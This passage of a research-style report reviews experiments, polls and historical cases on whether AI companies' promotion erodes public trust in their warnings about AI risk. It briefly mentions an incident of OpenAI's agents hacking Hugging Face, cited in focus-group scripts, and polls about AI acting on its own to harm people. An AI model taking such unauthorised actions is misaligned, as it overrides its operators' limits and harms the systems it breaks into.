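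The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. There was some sign in the second experiment that people thought present harms would matter less (a drop of 0.42 on a ten-point scale), but the larger third experiment found no such drop.

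The group that read only good news is more relevant to promotion, but the paper focuses on the distraction question. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so other researchers could check whether the good news made a catastrophe seem less likely. That would show whether promotion leaves people less ready to believe in the danger, but it wouldn't test whether promotion undermines trust in later warnings, because those readers weren't given one.

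Warnings about extinction may not be what moves people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

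This method ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if they all work. It didn't measure trust, belief, or actions such as signing a petition or calling a politician. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they had a practical interest in finding the most effective theme, but no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to rank low.

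Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They took these explanations from earlier research and did not test them. If the explanations are right, many people would ignore a warning about extinction even if no company had ever promoted AI. The timing is consistent with this, since the fieldwork took place on October 20 and 21, 2025, a month before Build American AI's first big campaign. But TechNet's campaign and a great deal of ordinary product advertising had already run.

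A longer warning to a willing audience can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard about the risk of extinction from AI. The audience's median estimate of that risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more. However, the study had no comparison group, and the audience was hardly typical, since they had chosen to attend and their median estimate was already 50 percent. Some may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

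People who use AI can often also judge a warning against their own experience. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) examined warnings about using chatbots for health information. Many participants already knew that chatbots make mistakes but knew less about the specific risks. Concrete descriptions of those risks lowered their trust in chatbots without making them more confident about when to rely on one. One participant objected that the AI in the examples was much worse than any they had used, and another thought the difference might be that they paid $20 a month for ChatGPT.

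This makes it seem more plausible that getting people to use AI would counter warnings about it, as Leading the Future hopes. Someone whose AI assistant has worked well for a year has personal experience to weigh against a warning, though that experience is poor evidence of what a much more capable model might do.

### When the messenger is a company

In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, having a scientist rather than a journalist deliver the news affected only one of the outcomes they measured, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. They cite an earlier study of home heating, by Hafner and others, in which the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness didn't matter either.

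This is weak evidence about company warnings. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so the two versions had similar authority, and neither messenger was selling anything. Americans also trust both academic researchers and independent technology journalists for guidance on AI safety, according to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). To test whether a suspected motive matters, an experiment has to include a messenger with something to gain.

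A Chinese experiment in April 2026 varied who delivered warnings about AI. In *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, for which Zhang (2026) has published the data, 635 adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on the social network Weibo. Each post described a visible or invisible risk of AI and was attributed to an AI system, scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. Participants rated how credible the information was, and reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading.

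No paper with the results seems to have appeared yet. The data should show whether people find a warning less credible from an AI company than from a scientist, provided the difference is fairly large. With about 106 people per source, the experiment had a four-in-five chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.4. But it didn't include any promotion of AI, and the published list of measures has no question about trust in the companies themselves. If people did find the companies' warnings less credible, the companies' advertising would be only one of several possible reasons.

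The most direct evidence so far on warnings from company leaders comes from American focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

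For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Warnings that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

These were not controlled experiments. The August script also included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction and left out an unpopular argument that AI makes people dumber, so the Hugging Face story may not be the only reason for the result. Engagious was looking for a message that would build support for safety rules, and focus groups are too small to represent the country. Still, the result fits Trippenbach and colleagues' finding that people respond to what feels concrete. It also suggests that a company may be more convincing when it discloses what its model has done than when its chief executive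 predicts what a future model might do.

The same project tested a script in favour of AI. Participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, longevity, food production and the economy, and they didn't accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an endlessly patient tutor for children. This supports an early step in the claim, that people see the promises as exaggerated. But the findings don't show whether hearing those promises changed anyone's reaction to the warnings, and the conservatives who were unmoved by Musk, Altman and Amodei may have distrusted them for reasons unrelated to advertising.

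## What surveys show about belief in AI companies and their warnings

When the leaders of AI companies warn that the technology could kill humanity, about half of Americans think they mean it, and 26 percent think it is marketing. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 adults from September 13 to 15, 2026, for the news organisation Politico. No other known poll comes as close to measuring how the public judges the motives behind the warnings.

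According to The Express Tribune, the 26 percent thought the purpose was to make AI products appear more powerful or important. Landymore calls this a "marketing stunt", a harsher phrase that may be his own. The wording matters because someone can think a company is using a real danger to sell its products without thinking the company invented the danger. About a quarter of respondents gave neither answer.

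In the same poll, 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk "significant" and 26 percent called it moderate. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. The answers about motives support Landymore's reading, that most Americans believe AI leaders, better than the risk figures alone do. But 63 percent see at least a moderate risk and only about half think the leaders are sincere, so at least 13 percent of the sample must see the risk without having called the leaders sincere, and the true share could be much larger.

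People can also think someone is sincere without believing them. For example, a person might accept that Amodei is really afraid and still think he is wrong.

The interviews began the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis had backed him within hours. A warning is harder to dismiss as one company's advertising when its rivals agree with it, so people may have judged the leaders' motives more favourably than usual that week. Pollsters do not seem to have asked the same question earlier, so nobody knows whether Americans thought AI leaders were more sincere before the promotional campaigns began.

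### Worried and distrustful at once

Quinnipiac University's survey *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same survey, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Only 3 percent trusted them "a lot".

The 73 and 74 percent figures come from the same poll and add up to 147 percent, so at least 47 percent of respondents must have been both concerned and distrustful. At a minimum, nearly half the country shares the fear that some AI leaders have expressed and does not trust those leaders.

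Other polls that autumn found similar attitudes. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 73 percent of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20 worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent held that view in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC from September 24 to 28. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though they would rather slow the technology than stop it.

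The share of people who appear to believe the warning depends heavily on the question. In the June poll that Jain reported, 27 percent of voters thought it *likely* that AI would drive humanity extinct. In September, 63 percent saw at least a moderate *risk* and 73 percent were at least *somewhat concerned* about a potential threat. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but much of the gap probably comes from the wording, because people can be somewhat concerned about a threat without thinking it likely. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own, the danger Amodei had just described.

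Support for slowing AI down is a poor measure of whether people believe warnings about its risks. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing, and 86 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that people supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Support could therefore stay this high even if a warning convinced no one.

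### What people think the companies want

In May 2026 the pollster YouGov asked 2,064 adults what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI (CBS News, 2026). Seventy-eight percent said the companies were trying to "give themselves more power", and the same share said they were trying to replace human workers. But 71 percent said the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 68 percent said they wanted to make tasks easier for people.

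By the same arithmetic as before, at least 49 percent must have said yes to both power and science. The listener in the worked example sorted companies into candid ones and strategic ones, but many real people seem to think that a company can want both to cure diseases and to have power over people. Another glowing advertisement may reveal little about the company's motives that these people didn't already suspect.

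In the poll, 86 percent of liberals and 75 percent of conservatives thought that the companies wanted more power. The poll preceded most of the year's major warnings.

### When opinion changed

Polls that repeat a question can show when opinion changed. The table uses surveys by Pew Research Center (2026), Gallup with Bentley University (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and Rutgers University (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 2026), as well as the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

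| Survey | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (summer 2023) |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Gallup | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
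| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Rutgers University | Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) |
| Lange | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

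When Pew's series began in 2021, 37 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI. Nearly all of the increase since then came between December 2022 and early August 2023, and the figure has since stayed between 50 and 52 percent. Leading the Future and its affiliates did not exist until two years after that jump.

In Gallup's surveys, by contrast, the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent by 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly improved for two years before slipping in 2026, though it is still higher than in 2023 or 2024. The trust question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank or a supermarket, so it is only a rough guide to trust in OpenAI or Anthropic.

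Gallup's trend fits the claim about promotion best, because trust in businesses fell during the first year of heavy campaigning. But it fell most among adults under 30, from 30 to 20 percent, while the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent. Worry about finding work seems at least as good an explanation as irritation with advertisements. Trust also fell among Republicans, from 41 to 35 percent, even though a Republican administration was promoting AI.

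### Data centres before the advertisements

The increase in opposition to local data centres is the largest and best-measured change of 2026. The Annenberg researchers interviewed the same 1,241 people in both waves and found that opposition rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). Because they compared each person's two answers, a change in who took part can't explain the rise.

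The second wave ended on July 19, six weeks before Build American AI announced its data-centre campaign, so the campaign can't have caused the increase and may well have been a response to it. Fortune (2026) reports that other trackers, by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, found opinion turning even earlier, in February and March. Someone who looked only at the autumn might see heavy pro-AI advertising and strong opposition in Ohio and conclude that the advertising had backfired.

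Electricity bills are a more likely cause. Fortune cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77 percent of respondents worried about higher electricity rates. People also became no more pessimistic about AI in general between the Annenberg waves, which suggests that they objected to data centers more than to AI itself.

The same survey offers some evidence on whether using AI makes people less receptive to warnings, as Leading the Future hopes. In the summer wave, 54 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, so using it may not have changed their minds. Even among heavy users, opposition to data centres rose from 48 to 60 percent. Rutgers University found that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI, close to the figure for all Americans,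 half of whom were worried.

### Blaming the doomsayers

Some of the industry's leaders think frightening talk has turned the public against AI. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips power most of the industry. In January 2026 he complained on a podcast about a "doomer narrative" that was "not helpful to society", TechSpot reported. According to Gizmodo, he said "90% of the messaging" was about pessimism and the end of the world, and that it scared people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. By May he was accusing some chief executives of having a "God complex" (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*).

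In March, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes his remark alongside an NBC News poll in which only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively. In April, after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called some of the talk about AI "not necessarily responsible". Fortune (2026) reports that police found a manifesto warning that AI would wipe out humanity.

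Altman's own complaint was about Anthropic. Amodei had warned of a "serious employment crisis" just after his company unveiled a model it considered too powerful to release widely. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reports that Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and said that doomerism had not helped. Such marketing can make AI less popular with the public and still appeal to the people who buy it for large companies. In March, the month after Anthropic raised $30 billion, Axios noted that describing AI as immensely powerful impresses investors and business customers but alarms consumers.

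Huang and Altman's best evidence comes from 2023. The jump in concern that Pew measured coincided with the March open letter calling for a pause and the May statement, signed by Altman himself, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But ChatGPT had come out only weeks before Pew's December 2022 survey, so over the same eight months millions of people also saw for the first time what a chatbot could do, and could work out for themselves what it might mean for their jobs or their children's homework.

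Evidence from 2026 gives less support to the view that warnings damage AI's reputation. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Most of the year's major warnings came in between, from the Mythos announcement to Amodei's call for a slowdown. The answers hardly changed, with 53 percent expecting more harm in September. The Reuters/Ipsos figure for negative views rose three points in a month, which could be due to chance. Perhaps the people whom warnings could frighten were all frightened by 2023, but there is little sign that six months of far more alarming warnings did much further damage to AI's reputation.

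Huang has also pointed to China, where people trust AI more. Axios cites a Stanford report in which more than 80 percent of people there were optimistic about AI, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Chinese citizens hear less from American executives about extinction, but they also have a different economy and a censored press, and their government promotes AI heavily. The gap is therefore as consistent with promotion raising optimism in China as with frightening talk lowering it in the United States.

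### Amodei's answer

On August 15, 2026, Amodei replied to people who blamed him for AI's bad image. Willison (2026) reproduces the main passage. Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but described the problem as "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that went back decades. He thought ordinary people suspect that companies, governments and the technology industry are always finding new ways to cheat them. Some people had urged Anthropic to run a "glitzy marketing campaign", but he didn't think it would help. He said that promising AI will cure cancer had become a cliché that most people found deceptive, and that "actually curing cancer" would work. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

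Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, adds that Amodei thought being honest about risks was no worse for public trust than ignoring them, and might be better. Ma also notes that Amodei and Altman had recently softened their predictions about jobs while their companies prepared to go public. Amodei had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation in which his own warnings did no harm.

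Low trust came before the big campaigns. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans in April 2025, and 76 percent a year later, thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI. Gallup also measured lower trust in 2023 and 2024 than in 2026. Decades of distrust may have made people quicker to react, but something else must have changed to make concern jump in 2023 and Gallup's measures get worse after 2025.

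Undelivered promises could explain a gradual souring of opinion, and Amodei may have overstated his case on this point. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that 57 percent expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, by far the most favourable answer on any subject. So most people don't seem to think medical progress from AI is a fantasy. They may still find an advertiser's promise of a cure deceptive, which would fit with the focus groups that rejected many pro-AI claims about health.

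His prediction that an upbeat campaign would not work has held up so far, in the limited sense that opinion has not improved. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who felt more excited than concerned about AI went from 10 percent in June 2025 to 9 percent in June 2026, while Leading the Future and Build American AI were launching and starting to spend. But opinion might have been worse without the campaigns, and much of the money went to other things.

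### Warning and building

A third group of critics blames the companies for continuing to build the technology they warn about. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* observes that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on extinction and that AI founders now seem baffled when people take them at their word. After Coxon's resignation, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said millions of people were suddenly wondering why anyone would race towards a technology that "its own builders believe could destroy us." People who ask that question believe the warning, and it makes them think less of the company that gave it.

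AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of extinction diverts policymakers from harms that are already happening. It notes that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't list societal collapse among AI's risks, but by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's language. On this view, the wide belief in extinction risk is a public relations success for the companies.

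Gallup's polls showed trust in businesses improving for two years after the warnings of 2023. If most people had thought it hypocritical to warn about AI while building it, trust should have fallen. But Gallup didn't ask about the AI laboratories, so people could have lost trust in them without it appearing in the polls. The share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent between late 2024 and August 2026. None of these polls included a question about whether AI companies were hypocritical, so that anger could be about something else, such as electricity bills.

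### Why people believe a danger but not the people who describe it

Many Americans share AI companies' fears about AI but do not trust the companies. Several explanations are possible, and they have different implications for promotion.

Some people may believe the warnings because they think the companies would rather not give them. The half of Politico's respondents who called AI leaders sincere could include many such people, although Politico didn't ask whether giving a warning hurts a company. The 26 percent who suspected marketing resemble the listener in Case A of the worked example, for whom promotion lowered belief in a later warning by 12 points. If the half who saw sincerity all reasoned like the listener in Case B, promotion would raise their belief by 7 points. The two effects would then nearly cancel out across the whole population (26 percent of −12 is about −3, and 50 percent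 of 7 is 3.5). The numbers in that example were invented, and thinking a speaker is sincere is not quite the assumption in Case B. Still, average belief could stay about the same even if promotion made many people believe the warnings more and many others believe them less.

People may also have learned about the danger from sources other than AI companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents preferred that scientific bodies and regulators, rather than AI companies, decide how advanced AI develops, though the institute campaigns on AI risk and chose the questions. By September 2026, people could have heard warnings from independent scientists, politicians such as Bernie Sanders, and Coxon, and read about the Hugging Face hack, which was alarming in itself. However, 69 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the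 news of the companies' own call for a slowdown, so most people had heard from the companies too.

Fear of AI is also much older than these companies. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC poll, explained his worries to Ortutay and Sanders by describing the 1984 film "Terminator", "where the robots came back and killed everybody". In February 2026, months before the September warnings, 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). That is almost identical to AP-NORC's 64 percent in September, but Pew's respondents could also answer "not sure", and 16 percent did. Leaving them out raises Pew's figure to 75 percent, so the two polls can't show whether the September warnings had any effect.

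The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, had found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. This is some evidence that people were not already thinking about extinction. However, people can rank a risk last and still believe in it, because jobs, children and bills are more immediate concerns.

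Lastly, people may fear AI partly because they distrust the companies that make it. The danger of a powerful technology depends on who controls it, and many Americans doubt that anyone responsible controls AI. Besides the 73 percent who worried that companies had not done enough to prevent harm, two-thirds of CBS News' respondents in May doubted that government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately. About 4 in 10 in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither political party on AI. People who think this way can distrust the companies and fear AI without contradicting themselves. Pauer and colleagues found a weak link between distrust and perceived risk across 33 hazards.

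This last explanation probably accounts for a good deal, since the polls with the highest levels of worry tend to mention what companies or governments have failed to do. It also counts against the claim that promotion undermines warnings, because if advertisements reduce trust in AI companies, they may make the public more afraid of what those companies are building and more willing to believe the next warning about it.

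### Why polls can't isolate the effect of promotion

None of these pollsters reported asking people which pro-AI advertisements they had seen. Even if they had asked, the answers would be hard to interpret, because people who already dislike AI may be more likely to notice and remember the advertisements. Their distrust would then appear to come from the advertisements, even though it came first.

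National polls are also too small to reliably detect a campaign's effect on trust. Suppose a campaign reaches one adult in 20 and reduces trust among those people by 10 percentage points, a large drop. Trust across the country would fall by only half a percentage point. If trust started at 27 percent, as in Gallup's survey, a pollster would need to survey about 120,000 people before the campaign and another 120,000 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. The polls described here had between about 1,000 and 3,500 respondents. Build American AI often aimed its advertising at Washington or a few states, which would make any effect on national trust even smaller.

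Larger samples would not help separate the effect of promotion from the effects of other events at the time. Over the year in which Gallup's measure of trust fell by 4 points, companies promoted AI, executives predicted mass unemployment, and communities fought over data centres. Each could have lowered trust, and some could have led to others. Advertisers also respond to opinion, and the sequence of events over data centres suggests that they spend most where they are losing the argument.

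Advertisements also can't lower the survey answers of the 45 percent of Americans who already have no trust at all in the companies' leaders. If promotion has damaged trust, the effect should be clearest among the 24 percent who still had some trust in September 2026, but they make up only about 310 respondents in a national sample of 1,300.

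## Communication practices that have kept or restored trust

Some institutions that manage risks to the public have kept its trust or won it back. Britain took food safety away from the ministry that supported farmers, and Denmark stopped using a vaccine and told people why. Finland and Sweden let towns refuse to host a nuclear waste store, and the United States requires drug advertisers to state side effects. Nobody assigned these practices at random, so the evidence that they helped comes mostly from comparing trust before and after, and there is no usable measure of trust from before the American rule.

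### A food regulator that doesn't promote food

Until 2000 the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food both supported British farming and oversaw food safety. After the BSE crisis the government gave food safety to a new body, the Food Standards Agency. Its first chairman, John Krebs, explains in *Establishing a single, independent food standards agency* that the agency's board had to put consumers first.

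From the start, the board discussed and decided food policy in public. At the end of his term, Krebs (2005) wrote that 50 to 100 people usually came to the meetings and that another 1,800 had watched his last one online. He contrasted this openness with the older habit of "decide, announce and defend". When scientists couldn't rule out that BSE had infected sheep, the agency said so.

In a 1999 MORI poll, most people distrusted the government on food. Three years later, about 80 percent of those who had heard of the Food Standards Agency (FSA) trusted it, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2002). It is hard to tell from these figures how far trust recovered, because the 1999 poll was about a government with a record of failure rather than a new agency with hardly any record. The minister also said that the old ministry had run no similar surveys.

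Later figures don't show whether trust in the FSA rose or fell over its first decade. In 2002, 71 percent of consumers had heard of the agency and 80 percent of those trusted it, which is about 57 percent of all consumers. Food Safety News' *Food safety less of a concern in UK now than decade ago* (2012) gives a figure of 64 percent. That is a rise if it covers all consumers, but a fall to about 52 percent if it covers only the 81 percent who had heard of the FSA by then. The agency also moved its trust question to a different survey in 2008, and trust appeared to drop after the move, as Bryson and Purdon (2010) explain in *Quarterly Public Attitudes Tracker*.

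The share of people concerned about BSE fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 45 percent in 2002, according to FeedNavigator's *Is food safety less of a worry now?* (2003). The FSA's openness may have calmed people, but so may the fact that the huge number of human cases some scientists had feared did not occur.

The Food Standards Agency's independence didn't fully protect it from distrust of politicians. Its report *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System* found that the share of people who trusted it to make sure food was safe fell from 78 to 69 percent between late 2022 and mid-2023, when trust in government was falling generally. Most of those who stopped trusting the agency said they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and distrust stayed low.

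The main drawback was that ministers gave up control over what the public heard about food. They could take some of it back, as a new government did in 2010 when it moved nutrition policy in England from the Food Standards Agency (FSA) to the Department of Health. The FSA also still tried to persuade the public, for example in a campaign against salt with a character called Sid the Slug. But unlike the old ministry, it had no industry to support, so it had less reason to play down a danger.

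None of these surveys shows whether people acted on the FSA's warnings. In 2005 an illegal dye, Sudan 1, turned up in more than 550 products. Shops took them off the shelves, so the recall would have worked fairly well even if shoppers hadn't trusted the agency.

### Denmark drops a vaccine

On March 11, 2021, Denmark paused AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of severe blood clots in vaccinated people, one of whom had died in Denmark. Officials said it was too early to know whether the vaccine was the cause. The Danish Health Authority explained in *Vaccination with the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca is put on hold* (2021) that it wanted people to trust it to vouch for the vaccines on offer. It also published a worst-case timetable that left AstraZeneca out, so people could see how long they might have to wait.

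In April Denmark became the first country to drop the AstraZeneca vaccine altogether. Søren Brostrøm, director general of the Danish Health Authority, called the risk real but slight. In the authority's *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca*, he gave three reasons for the decision: the epidemic was under control, other vaccines were available, and many of the older people most at risk had already been vaccinated. He said he would not hesitate to use the vaccine in a violent outbreak.

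Danes seem to have understood the pause in AstraZeneca vaccinations as a warning about one product. *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) reports surveys of the same 1,491 people in February and after the pause. Among those still waiting to be offered a vaccine, 89.3 percent were willing to be vaccinated before the pause and 89.2 percent after it. Yet on a scale from 0 to 10, people rated the safety of AstraZeneca's vaccine at 5.35 and Pfizer's at 8.26.

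In surveys for the Danish Medicines Agency in April and again in June, 88 to 90 percent of respondents agreed that the authorities were watching the COVID-19 vaccines and would step in if unexpected side effects appeared (Lægemiddelstyrelsen, *Udviklingen i befolkningens kendskab til COVID-19-vacciners virkning og bivirkninger*, 2021). General worry about the vaccines fell between the two surveys. Over the same weeks, Denmark dropped Johnson & Johnson's vaccine from its programme, and the share of people who thought it unsafe rose from 15 to 29 percent. So people believed the warnings and still wanted the other vaccines. An AI regulator would hope for the same response after warning about a single model.

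Some researchers think the February-to-March comparison hides a temporary fall. *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance* (Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt, 2021) uses daily survey data from eight countries. Acceptance had been rising in nearly all of them until March 10, so a survey from early February sets the starting point too low. Compared with March 10, acceptance over the next six days was 11 percentage points lower in the five countries that suspended the vaccine, including Denmark, and showed no real change in the three that didn't. By April, acceptance in the suspending countries had partly recovered.

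That estimate depends on a single day, when the team interviewed only about 350 people in those five countries. Separate daily data from Denmark, with a simple yes-or-no question, show no fall. Petersen and colleagues suggest that the news made people less certain about being vaccinated without changing their decision. In *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, an analysis of the suspension's effects puts the rise in hesitancy at 4 points, mostly in the first week. Around Luxembourg, willingness was falling sharply until the European regulator declared the vaccine safe and most countries resumed using it, as Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022) found in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*

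All of these studies compare pausing a vaccine with not pausing it. They suggest that a public warning did little lasting damage to vaccination, but they can't show that hiding the blood clots would have been worse, because no country in them is known to have done that.

Denmark also began with unusual advantages. Petersen and Alexander Bor report in Good Authority's *Denmark appears to have beaten covid-19 for now* (2021) that over 90 percent of Danes trusted the health authorities and that political parties mostly presented a united front. By September 2021, 86 percent of people aged 12 and over had received at least one dose. Petersen had advised the government, so he was not a detached observer. The health authority also hired Roskilde University researchers to evaluate its communication. In *Evaluering af Sundhedsstyrelsens borgerrettede coronakommunikation* (2022), Gamerdinger, Lantz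 and Just also concluded that openness had helped to preserve trust, but they say that their data can't establish simple cause and effect.

*Denmark first country in the world to completely axe AstraZeneca vaccine* (Wenande, 2021) reports that the decision set the vaccination timetable back by three weeks. Infections were low, so the country could accept the delay. The decision also did harm abroad, because part of the fall in acceptance that Petersen and colleagues measured came after suspensions in other countries. An AI company that reports a danger in its own model may similarly make people warier of its competitors' models.

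### Towns that could say no

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gives a town the right to refuse a nuclear facility. The waste company Posiva studied four possible sites for a permanent store of spent fuel and chose Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power station. About 60 percent of residents said in a survey that they would accept the store. In January 2000 the town council voted in favour, 20 to 7.

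In the 1980s SKB, the Swedish nuclear industry's waste company, sent drilling teams to places it had chosen itself, and local protesters drove some of them away. In 1992 SKB wrote to every Swedish municipality to ask for volunteers. Two northern towns, Storuman and Malå, agreed to preliminary studies and then voted against going further, and SKB left both. It finally chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, where about four in five residents supported the project. The municipal council consented in 2020.

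The United States considered several sites until 1987, when Congress ordered the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Large majorities of Nevadans opposed the project. The state's governor vetoed it in 2002, but Congress overrode him within three months. The Obama administration abandoned the site after the government had spent about $15 billion, and the country still has no permanent store for this waste.

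In 1991 a nuclear industry group also began advertising heavily in Nevada to assure people that the risks were small. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993) called the campaign a "risk communication fiasco". They concluded that it failed largely because people didn't trust the industry enough to believe it, and because documents came out that revealed a covert plan to manipulate opinion. Nevada, which was fighting the project, had funded much of this team's research, but the campaign's failure is not in dispute.

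The high support in Östhammar doesn't prove that the right to refuse created trust. Storuman and Malå had dropped out, so the towns still under consideration were bound to be more supportive than average. Östhammar and Eurajoki also had nuclear power stations, so many residents depended on the industry's taxes and knew people who worked in it. Nevada had no nuclear power station, and its residents remembered atomic bomb tests.

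Money also helped. Posiva paid to lease a historic manor in Eurajoki, and the town used the deal to build a new home for the elderly. In Sweden, the industry promised development money to both finalist towns, with three-quarters going to Oskarshamn, which was not chosen. Some people would call such payments fair compensation, while others would call them bribes.

Sweden's process survived a very public setback in January 2018, when an environmental court told the government not to approve the store without better evidence that the copper canisters would resist corrosion. SKB did more work, and Östhammar's council still voted yes two years later. Residents had heard a warning from a body with no stake in the project while they could still refuse the project. This may have made the remaining risk easier to accept, though nobody has tested that.

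Consent took 30 years. SKB wrote to the municipalities in 1992, and the government approved the store in 2022. AI companies that release several models a year would find even a three-year delay very hard to accept.

### Side effects in the advertisement

Since the 1960s, American rules have required advertisements for prescription drugs to present a "fair balance" of a drug's benefits and risks. A television commercial must state the major risks aloud and tell viewers where to find the rest. Since late 2024, it has also had to state the major risks in clear and neutral language, without pictures or music that distract from them.

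Experiments suggest that adding minor risks to a warning about serious ones can weaken it. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) ran six such experiments with about 3,000 Americans. Participants who learned of a drug's serious and minor side effects judged it less dangerous than participants who learned only of the serious ones, and were willing to pay more for it. People seem to average the risks when they should add them up. By the same logic, an advertisement saying that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon would sound less alarming if it also mentioned slow replies and spelling mistakes.

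Shortening the list of risks in a drug commercial helped people remember the risks and recognise the drug's benefits. Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues (2018) showed a commercial to 1,500 people with depression, insomnia or high cholesterol. Some saw the full risk statement, and others saw one limited to risks that were serious or that a patient could do something about. Adding a sentence saying that the drug had other risks did no harm.

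Better understanding doesn't necessarily bring more trust. In *Risk Communication in Regulatory Context*, Boudewyns, Eggers and colleagues review two decades of their institute's research for the US Food and Drug Administration. Plainer language, bolder type and similar changes often helped people take in risk information, but had little effect on their trust or on how risky they thought a product was.

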